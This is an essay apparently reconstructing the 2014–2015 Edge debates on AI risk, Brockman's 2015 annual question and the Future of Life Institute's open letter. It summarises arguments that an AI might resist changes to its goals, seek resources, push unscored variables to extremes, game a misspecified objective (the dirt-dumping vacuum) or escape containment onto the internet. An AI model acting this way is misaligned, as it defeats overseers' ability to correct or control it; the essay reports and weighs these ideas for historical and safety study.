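Kevin Kelly, whose comment also appeared on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, counted Lanier among those who had "raised an alarm about AI", although Lanier's talk had argued against such alarm while raising concerns of his own. Kelly had asked AI researchers whether the performance of AI was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in inputs such as processors and data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a scale for measuring it. He concluded that people had decades in which to correct mistakes. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators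 regretted, and he thought that if one did, people would change its program. Muehlhauser answered the claim about regretted decisions with the example of Knight Capital.

Kelly thought an AI preventing people from changing it was the least likely of many scenarios. He said it might just as well decide to let everybody change it, and he did not see how being unalterable would be an advantage. Muehlhauser replied with Bostrom's argument that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Kelly had come close to this argument himself a few sentences after his objection, when he noted that people cannot easily rewrite their own minds, guessed that being able to do so had been an evolutionary disadvantage, and added that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

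The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI seemed to offer nothing except a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Muehlhauser replied that neither Bostrom nor MIRI argued this way. He said that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did. In a recent survey, those scientists' median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted people to start working on safety early because they thought the problem might take decades to solve.

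Muehlhauser suspected that some of the commentators had not had time to read *Superintelligence*. They may not have felt any need to, because Musk and Hawking had started the public argument, and their statements contained almost nothing about a machine's goals or why it would protect those goals. Pinker was replying to the version of the fear that most people had heard.

Not all the comments were sceptical. Pamela McCorduck agreed with Bostrom and wrote that the perils of smart machines were as real as the benefits. She expected a slow inquiry involving lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and noted that the main American association of AI researchers had been holding panels on the ethics of AI for five years. Muehlhauser quoted her paragraph and said he agreed with it more than any other in the discussion.

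### Russell's reply to Brooks and Pinker

Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", came after Muehlhauser had published his reply. It begins with Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atom, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had suggested on Edge that the gap between calling something impossible and the breakthrough that makes it possible should be measured in centuries, and Russell answered that it may sometimes be hours.

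Russell used this example again in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay he wrote with Allan Dafoe for MIT Technology Review. It works well against anyone who is certain that something can't be done, but Szilard had only an idea within a day. By Russell's dates, Szilard did not demonstrate the reaction he needed, in uranium, until March 1939, five and a half years later. A roboticist cares about the time between the idea and a working machine. Still, five and a half years is much less than a century, and Russell wrote that the story proved nothing about AI. He thought the worriers needed only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", which is a low bar, though perhaps a reasonable one when the possible loss is so large.

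Russell's own argument assumes only that machines become very good at making decisions, as scored by a utility function that the designer has written. They need not become conscious or evil. Human values are hard to specify, so the function may leave something out. If a system's score depends on only some of the variables it controls, Russell argues, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

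For example, suppose a planner has 100 square kilometres of land to divide between solar panels, *s*, and forest, *f*, so that *s* + *f* = 100. If the score is the amount of electricity, it depends on *s* alone, and the best plan is *s* = 100 and *f* = 0. The planner cuts down even the last tree, without any hostility to forests, because using the land for panels produces a little more electricity and trees add nothing to the score. This happens because panels and forest compete for land. If the forest stood where no panel could go, the planner would have no reason to touch it. Russell's second premise makes such competition likely, since he, like Bostrom, expects any sufficiently capable system to look for more resources.

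Russell's argument answers Pinker directly. The machine he describes can do great damage while pursuing exactly what it was told to pursue, even though it has no alpha-male psychology and no desire to rule anybody. He compares it to King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who got what they asked for rather than what they wanted. His argument also partly answers Brooks, because better decision-making was already the main aim of AI research, on which Russell says people were spending billions of dollars a year. He leaves open how long it would take to get from the systems of 2014 to one that could do irreversible harm.

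Russell wanted the field to change its goal from intelligence as such to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and he did not want governments to regulate basic research. He thought AI researchers should treat alignment as part of their job, as fusion researchers treat the containment of hot plasma. He did not explain how anyone could prove that a machine shares values he called "very difficult to pin down".

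In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was considering whether to fund work on AI risk. Its report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* refers readers to the Edge discussion for arguments against worrying, and calls them "broadly representative" of those the organisation had seen. This describes which objections were circulating, not how many experts held them. The report also describes the discussion as a response to *Superintelligence*. This is true of some comments, but Lanier never mentions the book or Bostrom. If Muehlhauser and Russell were right, the usual objections to Bostrom in 2015 mostly addressed arguments he had not made.

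### Musk's comment

Within days of the talk's publication, a comment by Musk appeared below it and then disappeared. Musk wrote that progress in AI was "incredibly fast", close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He specified that he did not mean narrow AI, which does one task. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". He added that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet, but that it remained to be seen whether they could.

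Somebody had saved a screenshot, and it spread quickly, but the copies differ. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* includes a sentence that most outlets did not print, in which Musk says that he is "normally super pro technology" and had never raised the issue until recent months.

Accounts also differ on how the comment reached Edge. According to Business Insider's *Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, Musk posted it there and it disappeared minutes later. Bednar reported for the website redOrbit that Musk's representatives confirmed he had written the words, but said he had emailed them to Brockman and had not meant them for publication. They also said he planned a longer blog post.

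Before this was known, a reader in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on LessWrong, guessed that a crank had written to Edge in Musk's name, because "10 years at most" sounded too overconfident for him. The representatives' statement rules that out. Their account of the email is plausible. Brockman had asked for comments that he hoped to publish, which suggests that he was collecting contributions as an editor rather than letting anyone post on the site, so he could easily have mistaken an email from Musk for a contribution. Musk may instead have meant it for publication and changed his mind when he saw the reaction.

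Either way, Musk's timeline was much shorter than those of other people who worried about AI. That same week, Muehlhauser quoted MIRI as saying that it did not think human-level AI was likely in the next decade or two. Kelly had found no sign of exponential improvement. In January, DeepMind's founders wrote on Edge that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers". Musk had invested in DeepMind and may have seen things that outsiders had not, but that also meant outsiders could not check his claim.

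Musk's five-year period ended in November 2019 and his ten-year period in November 2024. One LessWrong reader later returned to the thread to say the prediction was wrong, and another pointed out that the ten years were not yet over. Musk never said what he meant by "something seriously dangerous", and strictly he had predicted a risk, which can be real even if nothing dangerous happens.

### Who came back in January

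Sixteen of the eighteen commentators on Lanier's talk also answered the January question: Brooks, George Church, George Dyson, Neil Gershenfeld, Stuart Kauffman, Kelly, Kai Krause, Lawrence Krauss, McCorduck, Sendhil Mullainathan (who wrote his answer with Jon Kleinberg), Pinker, Robert Provine, Russell, Michael Shermer, Smolin and D. A. Wallach. The other two were the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft. Neither Lanier nor Musk answered the question. Of the people whose work Brockman had mentioned in his introduction, Bostrom, Rees and Markoff answered it and Joy did not.

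Sixteen of the eighteen participants in the November discussion also answered the Edge question in January. Many of them would probably have done so anyway, since Edge's regulars tend to answer the annual question whatever it is. The sixteen were only about one in twelve of the January contributors. The rest had not joined the November discussion, though they may have read it.

It is unclear whether the discussion gave Brockman his question. One article on Edge's press page mentions the heated response to Lanier immediately before the choice of the 2015 question, but the machine translation is too garbled to show whether its writer knew of a connection or assumed one. A more concrete link is that Kelly and George Dyson, who both took part in the discussion, were two of the three people Brockman usually consulted about the annual question. They were arguing about AI on his website only weeks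 before the answers came in, though he may not have consulted them that year.

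## How the question was worded in December 2014

Brockman introduced the 2015 question with a text of a little over 300 words. It is the best evidence of what he thought he was asking, and if he sent it out with the question, most contributors read it before writing their answers.

### The preface

The text on Edge begins with the debates of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think or be conscious. Brockman wrote that these debates had led to new conversations about how to deal with "the forms that many argue actually are implemented", by which he seems to have meant AI programs that already existed. He warned that "these 'AIs'" could pose existential risks if they achieved superintelligence. He credited the word "superintelligence" to Bostrom and borrowed the title of Martin Rees's book, *Our Final Hour*, to describe the outcome. He then quoted Hawking, who had "recently made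 international headlines".

Brockman presented the danger from AI as the latest stage of a debate about minds. That history is doubtful, because Bostrom's argument did not grow out of the dispute about whether machines can really think and does not depend on it.

Brockman's preface also blurred Hawking's distinction between existing AI and full AI by presenting existing programs as the ones that might become superintelligent. Like the BBC, Brockman left out Hawking's "I think", and he wrote that Hawking "noted" the danger, a verb people normally use for facts. But he kept the words "full" and "could".

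The question comes next, followed by "But wait!" and seven more questions. Brockman asked what the machines might be thinking about, whether they had feelings and whether they expected civil rights. He asked what kind of government an AI would choose for people, what kind of society AIs would want for themselves and whether that society would be separate from ours. He also asked whether people and AIs would include each other in their "circles of empathy". These questions take up about 70 words, compared with about 45 for Bostrom, Rees and Hawking together.

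Brockman then mentioned Lanier's recent feature and his circle's early conversations about AI, and named McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Asimov's *Machines That Think*. The 2015 question uses the same wording as Asimov's title, so Brockman may have taken it from there rather than from the December headlines about "thinking machines".

In the last paragraph he wrote that it was "time to grow up". He had had enough of science fiction, naming *Star Maker*, *Blade Runner*, *2001*, *Her*, *The Matrix* and the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. (He did not name *The Terminator*, which Musk and AFP had both mentioned.) He also wanted to give Alan Turing and the other pioneers "a well-deserved rest". Then he repeated the question word for word, "this time with rigor".

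The rigour is hard to identify, because Brockman defined neither "machine" nor "think" and had just asked his readers to imagine an AI choosing their government.

### What Brockman left out

Musk is the most obvious omission. Brockman may have avoided naming him because of the comment that disappeared from Edge in November, or he may have thought Hawking's sentence was enough.

The open letter is missing because the Future of Life Institute did not release it until 11 January. Brockman could have added it before the answers went online, or soon afterwards, but apparently he didn't. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) copied the opening of the preface on 21 January, and that text matches the current version on Edge.

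The preface also doesn't explain how a machine would do harm, so someone who read only the preface would have learned that three eminent men were worried but not why. Brockman used only one of the four steps in Bostrom's argument, the claim that machines might surpass people, and he put it in an "if" clause.

Brockman also didn't ask when thinking machines might arrive or how likely they were. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, still gave estimates in his answer, putting the chance of general-purpose AI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. He said he got these figures by multiplying the probability that his own sceptical analysis was wrong by a number closer to what AI experts tended to give. Steven Pinker joked that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", which can't be scored as a forecast.

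### When Edge asked and when people answered

The preface in its present form must be later than 2 December, when Hawking spoke to the BBC. Mario Livio's recollection of when the question reached him also points to December. But Brockman could still have settled on the question in the autumn, tried it on a few people he trusted, and added the reference to Hawking later.

Two of Brockman's invitations from other years are public because the American authorities released the correspondence of one recipient, Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Brockman emailed him the 2011 question on 31 December 2010, according to Epstein Exposed's *Jeffrey Epstein invited by literary agent John Brockman to contribute to Edge.org's* (2025), an entry in an online archive of those documents. Brockman sent the next year's invitation on 14 December 2011. The timetable was also different in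 2009, when Brockman (2009) wrote to a White House official on 4 November to propose that President Obama ask that year's question.

The December 2011 email is the most informative. In *The Edge Annual Question 2012*, Brockman (2011) wrote to about three dozen people, mostly entrepreneurs and investors, including Musk, because he wanted "a dozen or so" early answers. Essays were due at 5 p.m. on Thursday 12 January, and Edge planned to publish them at midnight on Saturday, a little over two days later.

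A similar schedule would fit what is known about 2015. Bostrom finished his answer before the Puerto Rico meeting ended on 5 January. Omohundro wrote that 2014 "appears to have been a turning point", as though the year was over. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, began with a program that two Swiss artists had built "last year" to buy random items from an anonymous online market. The curator Hans Ulrich Obrist mentioned a poet who "will celebrate" her ninetieth birthday in 2015. This wording is weak evidence, though, because anyone expecting to be published in January might have written as if it were already January.

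The publication date is more certain. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung printed answers by David Gelernter, Peter Norvig and Douglas Coupland on Friday 16 January, according to Edge's press page. Newspapers may have had the essays slightly before the public did, since the 2011 email put the press under an embargo until publication. But by the next morning, readers were joking about the collection in the MetaFilter thread *What do you think of machines that think?* (2015). The Süddeutsche's first selection appeared 45 days after Hawking's interview, so anyone who received the preface that mentioned Hawking had about six weeks at most to answer, including Christmas, and probably much less.

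The 2011 email also contained what Brockman called his "editorial marching orders". He limited contributors to 1,000 words and told them to "go deeper than the news". He also told them not to mention their own books, push a "well-known agenda", use footnotes or links, or reply to other people's essays, which he was posting on a private draft page.

If Brockman sent similar instructions for 2015, they would affect how we should read the answers. A contributor reacting to Hawking or Musk could have left out their names because Brockman wanted something deeper than the news. People who worked on AI safety might have held back to avoid pushing an agenda. Rafaeli's remark that Edge had told him to be brief suggests that there was at least a word limit. The draft page may no longer have existed by then, since Omohundro wrote that contributors had not seen the other responses.

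The 2011 email included that year's preface along with the question. Brockman probably did the same in 2014, but if he sent some people only the question, neither Hawking's name nor the follow-up questions could have influenced them.

### "You" and "think"

Brockman cared a good deal about wording. In Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, Brockman (2010) described how he had chosen that year's question, "How is the Internet changing the way you think?" He had considered asking about the way "we" think, but he believed that people answer a "we" question as if they were giving a speech or writing an expert paper. He chose "you" to get them to talk about their own experience.

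Pinker advised Brockman to choose "we". He pointed out that a technology could benefit each person who chose to use it and still leave the culture worse off, through what economists call externalities. Brockman chose "you", hoping for "a wider range of individualistic responses".

Brockman used "you" again in 2015. Pinker's objection seems stronger here than it was for the internet, since human extinction would not be a matter of personal experience. But Brockman wanted surprising answers, not a count of how many people held each view. Someone running a survey would want to decide the form of the answers in advance so that they could be compared.

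Contributors had more trouble with the word "think" because they had to decide what it meant. Matthew Lieberman, a psychologist at UCLA, offered two definitions. If thinking means turning information into useful output, then Pascal's mechanical calculator did it in the seventeenth century, and our kidneys probably do it too. If it means experiencing a thought, then Lieberman was "not terribly confident" that machines would ever do it. Scott Draves, a software artist, argued that a brain is a machine, so thinking machines have existed for millions of years. Obrist specified that he meant non-sentient machines that follow algorithms. Michael Vassar, a co-founder of the medical research company MetaMed, took "think" to cover everything that people do with their brains, and concluded that no machine yet thought.

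These four writers would have disagreed about whether thinking machines existed, although they might have agreed about what any actual machine could do. Some of the essays that look sceptical about AI are really about the meaning of the word "think". Eldar Shafir, a psychologist at Princeton, accepted that a brain is a kind of computer but doubted that a machine could long for love, or feel torn between a lover and a father as Verdi's Aida does. If it couldn't, he wrote, then perhaps it could not "fully think". Even if he is right, such a machine could still be very good at obtaining electricity.

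Alison Gopnik wrote in her newspaper column, which Edge excerpted, that she was not sure the question was the right one. She repeated an old remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, and preferred to ask whether machines could learn as well as three-year-olds. The comparison also applies to danger, since a submarine can sink a ship whether or not anyone says it swims.

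### Feelings, rights and governments

Brockman's follow-up questions also let contributors write about AI without discussing whether it was dangerous. Moshe Hoffman, a research scientist at Harvard, followed them most closely. He imagined AIs that develop rights and a government as people did. They insist that nobody may take a machine offline, but see nothing wrong with letting a disabled one run out of battery. Computers in thinly populated clusters get more votes than those in crowded ones. The essay satirizes human morality, which Hoffman thinks is shaped more by individual incentives than by any principle.

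The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin asked whether machines would ever have a sense of self. They thought that machines competing for resources might develop one, and that it would probably be collective, a little like an ant colony's, because machines could read each other's minds directly. They were also hopeful because a machine with a self might be capable of empathy and so might protect people. Their argument connects feelings to safety, but it differs from Bostrom's, in which feelings would make a sand-counting machine safer only if they changed its goal.

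Gregory Paul, an independent researcher who writes about dinosaurs, also reversed the question. He expected thinking machines to take over the planet whether people liked it or not, so he thought the important question was "what do they think about old-fashioned human minds?"

The newspaper El Mundo also included the follow-up questions in the introduction to its selection, asking whether thinking machines should have civil rights and whether we would feel empathy for them.

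This doesn't prove that Brockman gave contributors these ideas. Writers had been discussing robot rights for decades, and a psychologist asked about thinking machines will often write about feelings unprompted. There is also some evidence that contributors paid little attention to the preface. Brockman had directly asked them to leave out science fiction and let Turing rest. Pinker discussed Turing in his first paragraph, the founders of DeepMind ended with a quotation from him, and Hoffman's AIs invoke his "divinely inspired will". Lieberman brought up Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the physicist Maria Spiropulu mentioned the Cylons, the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*. Contributors who ignored these requests, or never saw them, may not have been much influenced by hints in the preface.

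### Hawking's name

Brockman quoted Hawking at the top of the page, which gave contributors a claim they could support or reject. Someone who wanted to write about memory or translation might otherwise not have mentioned extinction, but now leaving it out could look like evasion. Spiropulu complained of "a lot of technopanic" among "very thoughtful and otherwise fearless" people, "so everyone is forced to pay attention". Her description fits Hawking, though she didn't name him.

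His sentence also made the claim easy to dismiss because it gave no reasons for it. A contributor could call the fear exaggerated without finding a mistake in anyone's argument.

Pinker's answer looks like a clear case of this. He called current fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and compared them to the Y2K bug, the software fault that people had expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. But his best-known line, about alpha-male psychology, had already appeared in his November comment on Lanier, which he wrote before Hawking's interview and probably before he had seen the question. Omohundro likewise restated the argument about machines' subgoals that he had been making since 2008. The wording probably mattered least to people like these, who had already made up their minds, and most to those who had never written about AI.

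Nobody measured these effects. To do so, Brockman would have had to divide his list at random and send each half a different preface. The wording plausibly pushed some answers towards definitions, robot rights or a verdict on Hawking, but nobody can tell how many.

### The 2013 question and a neutral alternative

Two years earlier, Brockman had asked a question that was openly about danger. In Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013), contributors could name either something that worried them "for scientific reasons" and was not yet on "the popular radar", or something they had stopped worrying about even though other people still did, and they had to explain why.

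This question assumed that people worry, but it was fairly even-handed because it invited them to drop a worry as well as raise one. It also let contributors choose their subject, so choosing AI was some evidence that they thought it important. The philosopher Andy Clark chose it and argued that nobody needed to worry about super-AIs ruling the world unless the machines got culture first. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling also played down the risk, according to press items collected by Edge. Both men answered again in 2015, when everybody wrote about AI because Brockman had told them to. The size of the 2015 collection therefore doesn't show how important its contributors thought the subject was.

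Still, the 2013 wording would have worked badly for AI in December 2014. Hawking and Musk had already drawn public attention to AI, so a contributor who was worried about it would have had to choose another topic, while one who was not worried could have explained why it deserved less attention. The answers about AI would probably have come from sceptics.

Brockman ended the 2013 preface by thanking George Dyson for suggesting the question, and he thanked Pinker in the 2012 preface. He thanked nobody in 2015, so that year's question may have been his own idea.

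A more neutral question for 2015 might have read:

> Do you expect machines to become as good as people at nearly all intellectual work? If so, by roughly what year? How likely is it that the result for humanity will be good, bad or mixed? Please give your main reason.

This version avoids the word "think" and doesn't mention anyone famous. People can answer no, and the question asks for a date, a probability and a reason. Aguirre had already given part of his answer. Freeman Dyson could have answered in one word, while DeepMind's founders would have had to give a year instead of "a generation of talented researchers".

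Even this wording is slanted. It treats human-level ability as the point that matters, so people mainly worried about the weapons or surveillance of 2015 would have had nowhere to say so. It would also have made a duller book, because a request for a year and a percentage wouldn't have prompted an essay like Schneier's, which asked how a court could punish a program that has no sense of shame and isn't afraid of prison.

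## The open letter of January 2015

In the first days of January, while Edge's contributors were finishing their answers, some of them attended a private meeting about AI in Puerto Rico. The open letter came out of that meeting. The Future of Life Institute released it on 11 January, no more than five days before Edge published the answers. Brockman had already asked his question, so the letter's release did not prompt it.

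### The meeting in Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark founded the institute in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied developmental psychology; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist; and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Volunteers ran the institute, which aimed to reduce existential risks. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Martin Rees and the Harvard geneticist George Church among its scientific advisers. Six of these ten founders and advisers also answered the Edge question.

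According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the guests arrived in San Juan by the evening of Friday 2 January and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* instead gives 2–4 January, and a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, gives 3–5 January. The talks began on the Saturday, so the Oxford dates probably leave out the opening reception.

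The eleven-member scientific organising committee included Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Seven of the eleven wrote for Edge. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, says that the meeting did not become public until it was over.

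Superintelligence was one of four themes, along with the economic effects of AI, how and when anyone might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. On Sunday afternoon Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Between sessions, the guests talked on the beach.

### The letter and its attachment

The letter circulated at the meeting before the institute released it. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on the institute's site on 11 January, though the institute's page for the letter now shows a date of 28 October 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The letter had more than 4,000 signatures a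 week later and has since passed 11,000.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and very mild. The signatories wrote that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its impact on society would probably increase. They thought the benefits could be huge, and did not rule out an end to disease and poverty. They wrote that the field had until then worked mostly on techniques that could serve any purpose, and they wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

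The closest thing to a warning in the letter is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

The twelve-page document attached to the letter was more specific. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version of it, began with problems that were already close. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits", so lawyers needed to work out who should be liable. The document also covers autonomous weapons, including whether anyone could enforce a ban and what "meaningful human control" would mean.

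The technical part explains why a system can go wrong even after engineers have proved that it works. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirements.

Russell and Norvig's textbook gives an example of a wrong requirement. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot picks up a kilogram of dirt, tips it out and picks it up again. After *n* rounds it has cleaned up *n* kilograms, but the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. This mistake is easy to see, but there is no general way to prove that a requirement is right, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check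 it against.

The long-term section of the document covers much of what Hawking and Musk had left out of their warnings. Russell and colleagues cited Omohundro and Bostrom on self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, and called for research on *corrigible* systems, which would not resist being switched off or given a different task.

They did not present any of this as likely. They quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion but still thought more research would be valuable. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is improbable. This is a reasonable argument for a modest research budget if the research would help, and someone could accept it without sharing Hawking's fears.

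### What the headlines made of it

World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) appeared two days after the letter and turned to science-fiction machines that conquer humanity by its second paragraph. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Gizmodo had "Letter of Warning" in its headline, although the article explained that the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was pleased that the attachment included autonomous weapons but regretted that there had been so few serious reviews.

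The headlines misdescribed the letter, though they had some basis. It came from an organisation that worried about human extinction, and Hawking and Musk had both signed it. A journalist who remembered their remarks from the previous autumn could reasonably see it as part of the same campaign. But this reading attributed Hawking's and Musk's fears to thousands of other signatories, many of whom may only have wanted more research.

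People close to the meeting tried to calm things down. An article that week on the website of CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, mentioned Hawking's view that human-level AI would transform human history, but added that such AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries". AI Magazine printed the letter at the end of the year as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015). It listed ten authors, all from AI research or AI companies, and neither Hawking nor Musk was among them. In their version of the research priorities, Russell and colleagues also "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI".

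### Musk's donation and Gates's remarks

On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he said that he agreed with them. Musk had been giving warnings since June, was one of the institute's advisers and had spoken at the meeting, but he made it sound as if the researchers had persuaded him. The letter did allow him to cite the president of the main American association of AI researchers, whereas in October he had spoken about demons only as a businessman.

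Anyone in the world could apply for the money. Most of it was for technical AI research, with the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015). The institute later chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and set aside $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Open Philanthropy, which had sent a staff member to Puerto Rico, also contributed funding. Headlines remained dramatic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* came out the day after the donation, and Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* covered the grants.

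Bill Gates expressed similar concerns on 28 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* reported that a user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption, but said that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

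Like Hawking, Gates did not explain why intelligence itself would be dangerous. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted that he had said in an interview the week before that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". The Edge answers had been online for at least twelve days by the time of the Reddit session, so his remarks there could have influenced only people who read the answers later.

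### Whether the letter influenced the Edge collection

The letter did not prompt the question, since all the evidence suggests that Brockman sent the question out in December, before the letter first circulated in Puerto Rico in January. Brockman might have heard about the plans for the meeting from one of its organisers, several of whom he was asking for essays. But he mentioned neither the meeting nor the institute in his preface, and Hawking's interview gave him a better-known reason to ask about AI. The letter and the question probably shared some causes, including Bostrom's book and the publicity around Hawking and Musk.

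The letter did influence at least one answer. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained about journalists who seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun. He encouraged people to read "our open letter" and wonder how the media could, "within a day", have described it as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of a robot uprising. He also reported that most of the AI researchers at "the conference" thought machines would more likely than not match people at all cognitive tasks within our lifetime. (That does not leave much room for the "centuries" in the CRASSH article.)

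Tegmark can hardly have written the passage about the media before 12 January. If it was in the essay when Edge published it, he must have delivered or revised the essay in the last few days before publication. This is quite possible if Brockman set as late a deadline as he had for the 2012 question. Tegmark may also have added the passage afterwards. Edge has changed parts of the page since then, because Tegmark's biographical note mentions *Life 3.0*, which he published in 2017.

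Few other contributors had a chance to respond to the letter. Those who finished before 11 January would have needed to attend the meeting or know someone who did, and the rest had only a few days. Bostrom mentioned the meeting in his answer but wrote before it took place. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the association of AI researchers, and DeepMind's three founders were all in Puerto Rico and signed the letter, but they did not mention it in their essays. The founders complained of "doomsday images" in the media, which could refer to coverage of the letter or to other reporting on AI since the summer.

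The letter more plausibly affected how people read the answers. Edge published them within days of the letter and of Musk's donation, when newspapers were covering both heavily. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, a contributor, wrote that thinking machines were "consistently in the news these days". Readers who had seen a week of such headlines might have looked for a verdict on the danger and paid less attention to the essays on consciousness or memory.

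Little direct evidence supports this, however. The press excerpts that Edge put below the question do not mention the letter. El Mundo and Sheizaf Rafaeli both introduced the collection by mentioning Hawking, whose warning was by then more than a month old. The Argentine newspaper La Nación asked whether AI was a promising development or a risk to humanity, without naming anyone. The letter may have helped keep the subject in the news, but journalists remembered Hawking's sentence rather than the letter.

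### The people in both groups

In its announcement on the day of the release, CSER identified twelve signatories who also wrote for Edge. The institute's list of prominent signatories adds four more: Church, Omohundro, the AI researcher Joscha Bach and the scientist and investor Alexander Wissner-Gross. At least sixteen of Edge's 192 contributors, or about one in twelve, therefore signed the letter. There may be more among the thousands of less prominent signatories, and some of the last four may have signed after their essays came out.

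Sixteen contributors also appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, though they are not all the same people.

| Connection to the letter or the meeting | Edge contributors |
|---|---|
| Signed the letter and appear in the photograph | Joscha Bach, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Dietterich, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Stuart Russell, Murray Shanahan, Mustafa Suleyman, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Alexander Wissner-Gross, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
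| Signed the letter but are not in the photograph | George Church, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro, Martin Rees |
| Appear in the photograph but not on the list of prominent signatories | Anthony Aguirre, Sam Harris, Tomaso Poggio, Michael Vassar |

Twenty contributors had a known connection to the letter or the meeting. Aguirre very probably signed as well, since he was a founder of the institute. Norvig helped organise the meeting but does not seem to have attended, since he is also missing from the list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

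About nine in ten contributors had no known connection of this kind. Of the sixteen people who commented on Jaron Lanier's talk in November and came back in January, only Church and Russell are among the twenty. Most of the Edge regulars who had been arguing about AI in public were therefore not among the people meeting about it in private.

The overlap is also poor evidence that the letter influenced the collection. Tegmark and Brockman were both choosing from the limited number of prominent scientists with something to say about AI. Someone like Russell would have been on both lists even if neither man had known what the other was doing.

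### What a signature meant

The letter committed its signatories only to the view that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, so the sixteen who signed did not necessarily agree with Hawking. Norvig signed it and then played down the danger in his Edge essay. An engineer who thinks that superintelligence is centuries away can still want a machine such as a vacuum cleaner to do its job properly. DeepMind's founders, who also signed, quoted Norvig's joke that people used to complain that AI was a failure and now complained that it was a success.

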